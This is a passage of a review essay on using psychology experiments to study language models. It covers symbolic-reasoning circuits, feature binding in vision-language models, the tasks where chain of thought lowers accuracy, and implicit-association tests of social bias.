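Webb and colleagues thought that researchers would eventually have to look inside the models. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), including Webb, did so with open models in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their main task was simpler than a letter-string analogy. The prompt contained random tokens in a pattern, such as "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by an incomplete example, "ks ixe". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "ks". Other prompts used the pattern ABB. With two complete examples, Llama 3.1 70B was right 95% of the time.

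Because the tokens are random, the model cannot have learned which of them go together. Yang and colleagues propose that it finds the answer in three stages:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the tokens within each example. At the second "iac", they find a match with the first token and pass on its position in the example instead of its identity. This position serves as the variable A.
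2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, look back from the end of the prompt to the last item of each complete example. Those items were all A, so the heads predict A.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token that A stands for in the current example and raise the probability of "ks".

The researchers tested this with activation patching on two kinds of prompt pair. In one kind, the first prompt follows ABA and ends with "ks ixe", and the second follows ABB and ends with "ixe ks". The right answer to both is "ks", but it is A in the first prompt and B in the second. Copying activations from the second prompt into the first should leave the answer unchanged if they carry the token "ks", but change it to "ixe", which is B in the first prompt, if they carry the variable.

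In the other kind of pair, both prompts follow ABA, but one ends with "ks ixe" and the other with "ixe ks". The variable is A in both, and the answers are "ks" and "ixe". Patching should change the answer only if the activations carry the token.

They scored each patch by how far it moved the model from the original answer towards the expected new one:

s = (new answer's score − original answer's score)_patched − (new answer's score − original answer's score)_unpatched.

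In an invented example, if "ks" scores 10 and "ixe" scores 6 before the patch, and "ks" scores 7 and "ixe" scores 8 after it, then s = (8 − 7) − (6 − 10) = 5. A patch that changed neither score would give s = 0.

Patching for variables had an effect in the early layers, mostly at the last item of each example, and in the middle layers at the end of the prompt. Patching for tokens had an effect in later layers at the end of the prompt. This order is consistent with the three stages. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell towards zero. When they removed heads at random, or low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of the model's heads to produce the same drop.

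They also trained a decoder to tell ABA from ABB using the outputs of the first two kinds of head. It was more than 98% accurate on tokens that were not in its training data. But those outputs contained some information about the particular tokens, so the heads do not carry pure variables. The symbolic induction heads were mostly distinct from the ordinary induction heads, which match literal tokens.

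Yang and colleagues found the three stages in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, but not clearly in GPT-2, which performed poorly on the task. They also found these stages for letter strings and for verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. The heads that mattered for ABA and ABB patterns overlapped considerably with those for letter strings, but much less with those for verbal analogies.

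### What the heads say about the dispute

These experiments are good evidence against the view that language models can only retrieve text similar to what they have seen. They also bear on Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 argument that a neural network either fails to capture the systematic nature of thought or captures it by implementing a symbolic system. Yang and colleagues think their models do implement such a system, though nobody built the symbols in. Millière and Buckner think it is still an open question whether mechanisms of this general kind amount to a classical symbolic system.

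The evidence is less informative about Lewis and Mitchell's results. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are closed models, so nobody outside OpenAI can look for the heads in them. The prompts also contained two or more complete examples, while the disputed problems gave only one. A model that has a mechanism for variables may still not use it reliably when the alphabet changes.

A follow-up study, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), repeated the patching on letter strings in the ordinary alphabet. Given two examples, a Gemma model that had to replace the first letter of a string with the letter before it in the alphabet got that letter right only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. This fits Webb and colleagues' view that a model can keep track of the roles in an analogy and still fail at a separate step, here finding the preceding letter.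 But the patching covered only prompts that the models answered correctly, so it cannot show what went wrong in the others.

It is also unclear how abstract the variables are. A variable in the full sense should not depend on the input's format. The symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, activations that represent the task shown in a prompt's examples. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) cites earlier work in which function vectors changed a model's behaviour but varied with the input's format.

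A more direct test would give an open model the same analogies in ordinary and shuffled alphabets and patch the heads in both. If the right variable were present even when the model gave the wrong letter, the error would come from a later step, such as finding the letter's position. If the variable were missing or wrong in the shuffled alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell's interpretation would be more plausible.

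### Letter strings in 2026

The GPT-4 results are weak evidence of what newer models can do. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five recent models on Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet problems, with 600 problems for each step size.

| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
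| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in Webb and colleagues' study solved 51.5% of the problems with steps of two, and every model except GLM-5.3 solved a larger share. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the problems with steps of one.

We cannot tell from these scores who was right about GPT-4. The newer models may have become better at analogies or at counting, or they may have used a program to count. Long and colleagues do not report whether the models could run code. The problems also all used one alphabet, which has been public since 2023, so the newer models may have seen it in training. Repeating the test with freshly shuffled alphabets would be easy and would remove that doubt.

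Some of the remaining failures may also be answers that follow a different rule from the intended one. With steps of two, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of the problems that asked it to fix a sequence, and GLM-5.3 solved 7%. In an example of this problem type using the ordinary alphabet, b f g h i becomes e f g h i, and the new string is h i r k l. The intended answer is h i j k l, but someone who thinks the rule is "change the first letter to e" will answer e i r k l. GPT-4 with code failed all ten of the corresponding problems in Webb and colleagues' preprint, but each of its answers fitted a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer as correct.

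## Visual search and verbal reasoning: predictions from human limitations

The letter-string studies used people's scores as a standard for the models. Human failures can be just as informative, because psychologists often know their causes. A researcher can take a task that people find hard for a known reason, predict which versions will cause errors, and test whether a model fails on those versions. If it does, the model may have the same underlying limitation.

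### The binding problem

Suppose a picture contains a red square and a green circle. An observer has to recognise two colours and two shapes, and also keep track of which colour goes with which shape. This second task is called the binding problem.

The difficulty depends on how a system represents objects. A conjunctive code has a separate representation for each combination, so eight colours and eight shapes require 64 of them. A compositional code has one representation for each colour and one for each shape, which makes 16, and anything it learns about red squares can help with red circles. But if it represents a scene by adding up the features of all the objects, then

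(red + square) + (green + circle) = (red + circle) + (green + square),

and it cannot tell the two scenes apart.

In 1980 Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed that people bind features by attending to objects one at a time. Three experimental results fit this idea:

- People find a green circle among red circles equally fast however many red circles there are. A green L among red Ls and green Ts has no unique feature, so they take longer as the display grows. If they have to answer quickly, they make more errors instead.
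- At a glance, people can reliably count only about four to six objects.
- When people are rushed or distracted, they sometimes combine features of different objects, such as reporting a red square when the picture showed a green square and a red circle. Psychologists call these errors illusory conjunctions.

### Vision-language models on the same tasks

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) looked for all three patterns in models that accept images as well as text. Their main results came from GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since replaced. They measured accuracy because reaction times are hard to obtain from these models.

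In the search task, each image had between 4 and 50 distractors, and half of the images also had a target. When the target had a unique colour, every model was right every time. When only the combination of colour and shape distinguished it, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added.

In the counting task, accuracy was very high for one to five objects and dropped sharply for six or more. It was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, and lowest when the objects were identical. Identical objects can't exchange colours, so these errors must involve a broader problem than mismatching colours and shapes, such as losing track of which object is which.

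To study illusory conjunctions, the researchers asked the models to describe scenes of up to 15 objects. They counted "feature triplets", such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. The first two share a colour and the last two share a shape, so an observer who mixes up the features might report a yellow X. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets.

Ku and colleagues treat these results as evidence at the algorithmic level. If objects interfere with one another more when they share features, the model probably uses a compositional code and processes several objects in parallel. A purely conjunctive code would have no shared features to mix up.

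### Does falling accuracy imply parallel processing?

The search results alone are weak evidence for this conclusion, because an observer without any parallel processing could produce both of them. Such an observer might inspect items one at a time and mistake a distractor for the target 1% of the time. When there is no target, it answers correctly with probability 0.99^N, where N is the number of items. This is 95% for 5 items and 61% for 50. If the target has a unique colour, the observer almost never makes this mistake, so its accuracy stays flat as N grows.

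However, such an observer should not be affected by feature triplets or benefit from seeing objects in separate images, because it judges each object separately. When Campbell and colleagues showed GPT-4V the objects from a visual analogy task in separate images, its accuracy at identifying all the features rose from 85% to 100%. This improvement and the effect of triplets are better evidence of interference, although separate images may also have given the model more visual detail about each object.

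The prompts also told the models to describe each object before answering. Unlike a person who gets only a glance, the models could go through the objects in order. Some errors may therefore have come from losing their place in the description.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, showed the same displays to 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models. The task was to find a solid yellow square, or a cube in three-dimensional scenes, among up to 256 items. Across 18 types of display, the models' error rates correlated at 0.82 with people's error rates and at 0.91 with people's response times. Zhang and colleagues point out that some displays may be harder for any observer, so the correlations could arise without a shared mechanism.

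The kinds of errors were less similar. People usually took longer when there was no target, but were more accurate on those displays. The models were strongly biased towards one answer, and which one depended on the distractors. When these were yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles, the models tended to answer "present". Illusory conjunctions could explain this, because the distractors form a feature triplet whose missing combination is a yellow square. But when textured yellow cubes replaced the blue spheres in the three-dimensional version, the models often missed targets and almost never reported false ones. The distractors still contained the features of a solid yellow cube, so interference between features cannot easily explain both biases.

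### How models tie features to objects

Researchers first studied the internal mechanism in models that only process text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used prompts stating, for example, that Alice's home is the French capital and Bob's is the Thai capital. To name Bob's city, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand. They proposed that the model adds a label to the activations for each name and each country:

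activation = vector for the word + vector for pair k.

Alice and France get the label for the first pair, and Bob and Thailand get the label for the second. The model answers by finding the country with the same label as the name.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the two labels and used it to swap the labels on the countries. The model then gave Bangkok for Alice and Paris for Bob, and its accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the labels on both names and countries restored it to at least 97%, as expected if only the match matters. Random vectors of the same size had no such effect. The model also made errors when the two labels were very close together, a form of interference.

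Feng and Steinhardt found these labels in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they examined, but found a different mechanism in one question-answering task. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models also use two other mechanisms to retrieve such pairs, because information about an item's place in the text becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list.

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found a similar system in Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. In this system, an object's label is its position in the image. The researchers had the model complete a caption that described all but one of several objects in an image. Using activation patching, they identified two groups of attention heads. The first group works out the position of the object missing from the caption, and the second uses that position to retrieve the object's colour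 and shape. When the researchers swapped the position labels of two objects, the model usually gave the other object's colour.

They then compared images whose objects shared many features with images whose objects shared fewer. The position labels were weaker when the objects shared more features. With 16 objects, accuracy was 59% on the images with more shared features and 79% on those with fewer. Replacing the weak labels with average labels from the images with fewer shared features raised accuracy from 59% to 70%, so weak labels account for about half of the gap.

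These findings support the idea that shared features cause binding errors, but they complicate the idea of parallel processing. The model has a binding mechanism and uses it to select one object at a time as it writes, so its errors come from flaws in that mechanism. Assouel and colleagues do not know why shared features weaken the labels. They also studied only one model, and the closed models in the behavioural study may work differently.

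Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, tested the account more directly. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the similarities between representations of coloured shapes correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from a compositional code and at 0.63 with that expected from a conjunctive one. When the model searched for a target, it attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

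The researchers also studied Molmo, a model trained to "point" by writing the coordinates of each object in turn. Its internal attention moved from object to object along with the coordinates, although nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for a later object, the model carried on from the later one and skipped those in between. They then trained three other models to point, which eliminated binding errors and helped with cases unlike those in training.

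Campbell and colleagues had suggested serial processing as a remedy in 2024, based on research on human vision. A remedy that works is better evidence for their explanation than a similar error curve. This evidence is not conclusive, because writing coordinates also gives a model more computation for each object.

### Search in newer models

In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked several models whether a display contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 items, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and o4-mini 54%, both close to chance, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 98%. The newer models therefore no longer show the drop in accuracy on displays of this size, though Campbell and colleagues used up to 50 distractors and Zhang and colleagues used even larger displays.

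GPT-4o's errors were nearly all misses. It scored 50% on displays of 32 items with almost no false alarms, so it must have answered "no" to nearly every one. An illusory conjunction would have produced a false "yes", so the human-like drop in accuracy seems to have had a different cause here.

Like McCoy and colleagues, Wick used token counts in place of reaction times. GPT-5.5 wrote more reasoning tokens as displays grew, but only when the target had no unique feature, which matches the main pattern in people. But in the human data Wick used for comparison, each additional item added 9.2 milliseconds to reaction times when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent, because confirming an absence means checking more of the display. GPT-5.5 showed the reverse, using about 5.0 extra tokens per item when the target was present and 2.9 when it was absent. Claude Opus 4.8 typically used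 only about five tokens in total and was still almost always right.

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 likewise wrote more for sentences that people find hard to process, but it often wrote around 1,000 tokens for simple ones too.

It is less clear whether the counting limit has disappeared. The two newest models counted Ts among Ls with 97% and 99% accuracy, but there were never more than four Ts, and the earlier models' accuracy only began to drop at six objects. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) still describes vision-language models as markedly worse than the brain at binding, although it cites studies from 2023 to 2025 for this claim.

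### Tasks on which thinking aloud does harm

Working through a problem in steps can reduce interference in language as well as in vision. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) found that words with similar meanings interfered with solving word analogies for both people and language models, and that this interference led people to reason step by step. But psychologists have found that people do worse on some tasks if they put their thoughts into words.

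Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used these tasks to predict when chain of thought would make a model less accurate. They looked for two conditions. Deliberation had to harm people's performance, and the reason for the harm had to apply to models as well. They expected three of their six tasks to meet both conditions:

- **Artificial grammars.** People see strings of letters generated by hidden rules and judge whether new strings follow them. Those who describe their reasoning do worse, apparently because some statistical patterns are easier to pick up than to state.
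- **Faces.** People who describe a face in words become worse at recognising it. Words capture separate features, such as the nose, better than the arrangement of the whole face.
- **Categories with exceptions.** People learn which of two groups each vehicle belongs to. Those who try to explain the groupings look for a general rule and take longer to learn the exceptions.

The table shows GPT-4o's results on all six tasks. The logic row uses the largest of three sets of problems, and the apartment row uses the choices where the best option was clearest.

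| Task | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammars | 94% | 63% |
| Recognising faces | 64% | 51% |
| Learning categories with exceptions | 2.9 passes | 12.5 passes |
| Detecting logical inconsistency | 53% | 94% |
| Judging when tilted cups will spill | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best apartment | 80% | 87% |

On the grammars, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o did when answering directly. Reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because the two models differ in other ways. But GPT-4o also did much worse with chain of thought. A more elaborate method that explores several lines of reasoning raised its accuracy only to 65%. On faces, all six models did worse with chain of thought, though the drop was not statistically significant for one of them.

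The vehicle task gives the best evidence about the cause. Each list had ten vehicles. One feature predicted a vehicle's group 80% of the time, and each vehicle also had a unique colour that identified it. With chain of thought, GPT-4o levelled off at about eight correct out of ten, the score it would get by following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions. When it answered directly, it usually got all ten right by the second or third pass.

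### Where the human pattern did not carry over

Liu and colleagues give a different reason for each of the other tasks. People who explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. Most of the models scored close to chance when they answered directly, so their accuracy could not fall much. Chain of thought also helped some of them use their knowledge of logic. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best at answering directly, got somewhat worse with chain of thought on two of the three sets of problems.

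In the cup task, people are better at judging the angle at which water will spill if they imagine tilting the cup than if they reason in words. The models have no experience of movement, and chain of thought made no significant difference. In the apartment task, people saw many facts briefly and chose better after a distraction than after deliberating from memory. The models had all the facts in the prompt and could add up the advantages, so reasoning often helped.

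These reasons are plausible, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the last three experiments may have removed the effect, and the abstract of the 2025 conference version calls the results on those tasks mixed. They also compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers and chain of thought. According to their conference poster, tasks chosen from psychology produced significantly more failures, and larger ones. The method is therefore useful for finding tasks on which reasoning lowers performance, whether or not people and models fail for the same reason.

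In the face task, people and models may do worse for different reasons. In the classic human experiments, people described a face from memory, whereas the models still had the image while they wrote. The description may be too crude, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or writing any long passage may draw the model's attention away from the image. As a control, researchers could ask the model to write an equally long passage about something else. If accuracy fell just as much, putting the face into words would not be the cause.

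Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and more recent studies have mostly used other tasks. Extended reasoning often improves results, but it still sometimes lowers accuracy. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B did worse at a palindrome test with its reasoning mode on. For Gemma 4 31B, the mode made almost no difference on tasks involving individual characters. People would presumably do better at palindromes if they checked the letters in order, so explaining this failure does not require a human weakness. *BrainBench* (2026) found that longer reasoning helped with questions about social intentions but hurt on some questions about everyday physics.

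The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. This could happen just because harder problems lead to longer reasoning. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that limiting reasoning tokens reduced errors on questions about other people's beliefs and intentions, so the extra reasoning itself caused at least some of those errors.

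## Word associations: finding bias that direct questions miss

People have little reason to hide what they think in experiments on letter strings or faces, but when asked about race, gender or religion, they may give the answer that makes them look fair or the one they think the researcher wants. Language models present a similar problem because post-training discourages prejudiced answers. Ku and colleagues therefore suggest using a test that social psychologists designed to measure associations without asking about them.

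### Reaction times in the human test

Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the Implicit Association Test in 1998. Participants sort words or pictures as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, they press one key for White faces and pleasant words, and the other for Black faces and unpleasant words. A later round swaps the pairings, so Black faces share a key with pleasant words. Suppose someone averages 700 milliseconds in the first round and 850 in the second. Psychologists interpret the 150-millisecond difference as a sign that the person associates pleasant things more strongly with White faces than with Black faces. The test also detects harmless associations. For example, people respond faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do.

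Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, the attitudes people report, from implicit bias, their automatic associations. People who say they believe in equality often still respond faster to stereotyped pairings. Apsel and Jones (2026) note in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* that measures of the two correlate only weakly.

### Julia, Ben and a list of words

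Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, replaced the keys with a prompt that lists words such as "salary" and "wedding" in random order and tells the model to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. They published the study in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* and renamed the measure from "LLM Implicit Bias" to the more neutral "LLM Word Association Test".

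For a test that pairs school subjects with "girl" or "boy", the score is

bias = N(girl, humanities) / N(girl) + N(boy, science) / N(boy) − 1,

where N(girl, humanities) is the number of humanities subjects the model paired with "girl", and N(girl) is the number of subjects of any kind it paired with "girl". The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one example, GPT-4 gave seven subjects to each word. "Girl" got English, humanities, music, arts and literature, but also biology and chemistry. "Boy" got physics, astronomy, engineering, maths and geology, but also philosophy and history. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another example, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", for a score of 1.

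Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes that psychologists had already studied in people. Nine were about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health, which included age and disability. The eight models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3, three sizes of Llama 2 and the small model Alpaca. The main tests ran from March to May 2024, and developers have since replaced all eight models.

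The models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The strongest associations linked the word "black" with negative words, guilt and weapons. Negative associations with African and Arab names were weaker, and the models showed none with Asian or Hispanic names. For sexual orientation, the bias favoured gay people. Larger models generally had higher scores.

Across 33,600 prompts, the average score differed from zero with a t-value of 76.39. The t-value is this large mainly because t grows with the square root of the number of prompts. Dividing by that square root gives a moderate effect size of about 0.42 standard deviations.

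### Decisions about two people

An association might be harmless if it never affected a model's decisions, so Bai and colleagues wrote a decision task to match each stereotype. In one, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then recommends which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. In another, it recommends which of two candidates, one Black and one White, should be a secretary and which should be an executive. GPT-4 tended to recommend Ben for the management workshop and the White candidate for the executive job.

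The models refused about 20% of the decision tasks, but none of the word lists. The bias in their decisions was also smaller, at about 0.22 standard deviations. If each decision counts as either biased or not, this means about 61% went against the marginalised group, compared with 50% by chance.

To test whether associations predicted decisions, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the probability of a biased decision would be about 73% at a score of 1. The association score also predicted decisions better than a measure based on word vectors from separate OpenAI models.

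However, this design makes a correlation more likely. When GPT-4 chose a workshop leader, the preceding text already paired Julia or Ben with words about home and work, and a model that continues text consistently would tend to follow those pairings. The researchers used one prompt so they could match each decision to a particular set of associations, as psychologists do with individual people. They acknowledge that the decisions closely resemble the word lists and may therefore be less like real decisions.

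The bias shrank when GPT-4 assessed one person at a time. It agreed that a female student should study science 91% of the time and humanities 100%. Comparative tasks are relevant because many employers compare candidates, but a model that ranks people unfairly might still assess each one reasonably.

### The same models under direct questioning

GPT-4 did very well on the usual tests of bias. When a question did not contain enough information to determine, for example, which of two unemployed people had not tried hard enough to keep a job, it chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. It overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Other studies have found similar gaps:

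- GPT-3.5 completed templates with sentences such as "Women are nurses as men are surgeons", then labelled the same sentences "wrong". Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, describe this 2024 experiment.
- *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models in English and Spanish. None showed bias when asked directly, but most paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".
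- *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (2023) used probes to find preferences between groups in the activations of models that declined to state any, though the models may not use this information.

One explanation is that post-training teaches a model how to respond to recognisable questions about prejudice but leaves most of what it learned from text in place. A list of words to sort does not look like such a question, which would also explain why the models never refused the word lists. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites evidence that explicit bias falls and implicit bias rises as models get larger. But comparing finished models cannot establish what post-training changed, because models of different sizes or from different companies differ in many other ways.

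### Black as a colour and black as a race

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made a better comparison by testing Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. They asked the model directly how much it agreed that, for example, "black" goes with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet", and tested it indirectly by asking it to pair the same words. An unbiased model should agree with about 0% of the stereotypes and choose the stereotyped pairing about 50% of the time.

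| Llama 3 70B | Agreed with the stereotype | Made the stereotyped pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| After post-training | 8.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training therefore reduced the bias in direct answers but increased it in the pairings. When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model made 38.5% of the stereotyped pairings, fewer than expected by chance. When the prompt made clear that the words were colours, it made 93.6%. They suspected that the model read the ambiguous words as colours, so its training against racial bias did not take effect.

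They investigated this with activation patching in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing prompts and inserted them into a question asking whether a blank word referred to race or colour. The score was

(change in the probability of "color") − (change in the probability of "race"),

so a positive score means the activations favoured colour. In the post-trained model, the score was 0.188 for the ambiguous words, almost the same as the 0.189 for words that clearly meant colours. It was −0.345 for names. In the base model, all the scores were close to zero.

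If failing to represent race causes the bias, making the model represent it should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white". Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and replacing activations in early layers worked best. Further training the model on 431 examples in which ambiguous uses of the words referred to race reduced the pairings to 42.4%. Training only the early layers worked equally well and interfered less with the model's ability to follow instructions.

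The activation experiment is better evidence for their explanation than the further training. Some of the training examples were about unequal treatment at work, so they may have taught the model about discrimination as well as how to interpret two words. The smaller model also did not show the contrast the researchers wanted to explain. Before any intervention, it agreed with 61.1% of the stereotypes when asked directly, compared with 8.1% for the larger model.

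Post-training could also have increased the pairings simply by making the model answer more consistently. A base model follows instructions unreliably, so some of its answers may be close to random, and reducing that randomness could turn a moderate preference into a nearly universal one. But this would not explain why names produced the opposite result. Sun and colleagues' account fits that result much better, though it may not apply to other stereotypes, because "Julia" and "Ben" have no second meaning like that of "black" and "white".

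### Reasoning tokens in place of reaction time

Lee and Lai object that Bai and colleagues' test measures a model's answers, whereas the human test measures how much effort the answers take. They counted reasoning tokens instead, as the o1 cipher study had done. Their prompt listed men's and women's names and words about careers and families, then gave a rule, such as always categorising men as related to career. The model had to apply the rule to one name, such as Steve. The other condition reversed the rule, so Steve belonged with family.

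The researchers ran ten tests on five reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B also used more on most tests. All five models used more when they had to put flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the method picks up ordinary associations as well as prejudices.

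Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse pattern on race and gender, using more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. Its reasoning often mentioned the Implicit Association Test by name and usually discussed bias. It refused 21% of the prompts, and 84% of its refusals came when the rule matched the stereotype, while 85% of o3-mini's came when the rule went against it. Lee and Lai left refusals out of the main analysis because they were much longer than other answers. They suspect that safety training explains Claude's results, but found no simple connection between what its reasoning discussed and the length of that reasoning.

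Token counts are more like reaction times than word pairings are, but the human test rushes people so that they cannot deliberate, whereas reasoning tokens record something like deliberation. A model might use more tokens because the association is hard to overcome, or because it rechecks an odd instruction. Lee and Lai suggest repeating the test with a strict token limit.

Reasoning can also change the pairings themselves. Apsel and Jones gave newer models Bai and colleagues' word lists for the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. The table gives the average scores.

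| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Apsel and Jones had expected reasoning to help because both people and models do worse at artificial grammars when they reason in words. If reasoning interferes with learned statistical patterns in general, it should also weaken associations that have nothing to do with social groups. They tested this with words such as "cause", which people rate as neutral but usually appears near bad things, and "restore", which usually appears near good ones. Reasoning did not significantly change these associations in any model.

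The reduction therefore seems to depend on the subject being socially sensitive. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning gives some models a chance to apply values from post-training. Reasoning had the largest effect on associations between race and guilt and the smallest on skin tone, where words like "dark" and "light" have common meanings unrelated to people. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a model has to represent race before its training against racial bias has much effect. The GPT comparison is less clear than the Claude one because GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models.

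### What the human test can support

Psychologists still disagree about what the human test measures. Many originally took it to reveal unconscious personal attitudes. Others now think it mostly reflects how often people encounter certain things together, whatever they believe. Studies of whether the scores predict discrimination have had mixed results. Ku and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis in support of the link, but Bai and colleagues quote its finding that the link varies greatly in strength and its advice that researchers ask when it holds.

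Given this dispute, researchers cannot assume that a word test is valid for models just because psychologists use a similar one for people. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly and say that their test does not measure whether anything is conscious. They recommend using it first, to indicate where to look for a problem. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field has no agreed way to choose between tests of bias, reconcile conflicting results or decide which ones will generalise to real use.

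*Bias in Language Models* (2025) compared three standard measures based on next-word prediction with bias in bedtime stories, descriptions of users and English exercises. The standard measures did not correlate significantly with bias in these longer texts, and picking the least biased model by a standard measure was no better than chance at finding the least biased model in the longer texts. The standard measures did not include Bai and colleagues' word lists, so the result does not refute their test, but it is a reason to check whether the lists predict behaviour in such tasks.

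### Forced choices

The word lists have no option for "neither". A model that would never mention gender when discussing salaries still has to write "Julia" or "Ben" after "salary", and it may reasonably interpret the prompt as a request for the conventional answer.

Forcing a choice can also exaggerate a weak preference. Suppose a model gives each stereotyped pairing a probability of 60%. If it picks names at random according to these probabilities, its average score will be about 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. If it always writes the more probable name, it will score 1. The score therefore depends partly on the method used to select words from the model's probabilities.

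But a forced choice alone cannot explain why the answers consistently lean in one direction. A model with no relevant association would show no bias on average, especially since Bai and colleagues varied the wording and shuffled the words. Their decision tasks share the weakness of forcing a choice, because each requires the model to give one person the less desirable role. A useful control would offer "either" as an answer and measure how much of the bias remained.

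The wording of a test can also create a false result. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2024) attributes some unexpected racial results to differences between the test sentences and ordinary text. Writers often mention a person's race only when it differs from what they expect readers to assume, so a sentence that specifies "white" may be unusual for reasons unrelated to prejudice.

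When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own answers, it mostly failed to notice the bias. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT was asked whether it might be wrong, and it immediately pointed out the bias in its pairings and offered an explanation. The fact that it recognised the stereotype shows that the pairing was not its only possible response. Its explanation is weaker evidence, because Claude's account of its own arithmetic did not match how it got the answer.

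### A statistic in the text or a bias in the model

In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica Hullman (2024) thought the findings should not surprise anyone. A model trained on enormous amounts of text will learn which words go together, and post-training changes its responses only to certain kinds of prompt. It would be very difficult to remove every unwanted association without also removing useful ones. For example, we might want a model to know that more women than men do yoga, or that men historically worked outside the home more often than women did. Bai and colleagues also do not want to remove all such associations, because a model without them could not recognise a stereotype.

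If people learn their implicit associations from patterns they encounter, those associations are still part of them, and a bias that a model learns from its training text is likewise part of the model. People could learn associations this way, since in 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues found associations like those in the human test in word vectors calculated from ordinary text.

Some researchers avoid the question of ownership. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) uses association tests to study why models wrongly flag harmless posts, without assuming that a model has anything like a subconscious. For this purpose, an association matters if it affects the model's decisions. Hullman likewise recommends focusing on tasks people are likely to give models, such as ranking job applications, and comparing the models with the people who would otherwise do the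 work.

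## Choices under uncertainty: cognitive models fitted to people and language models

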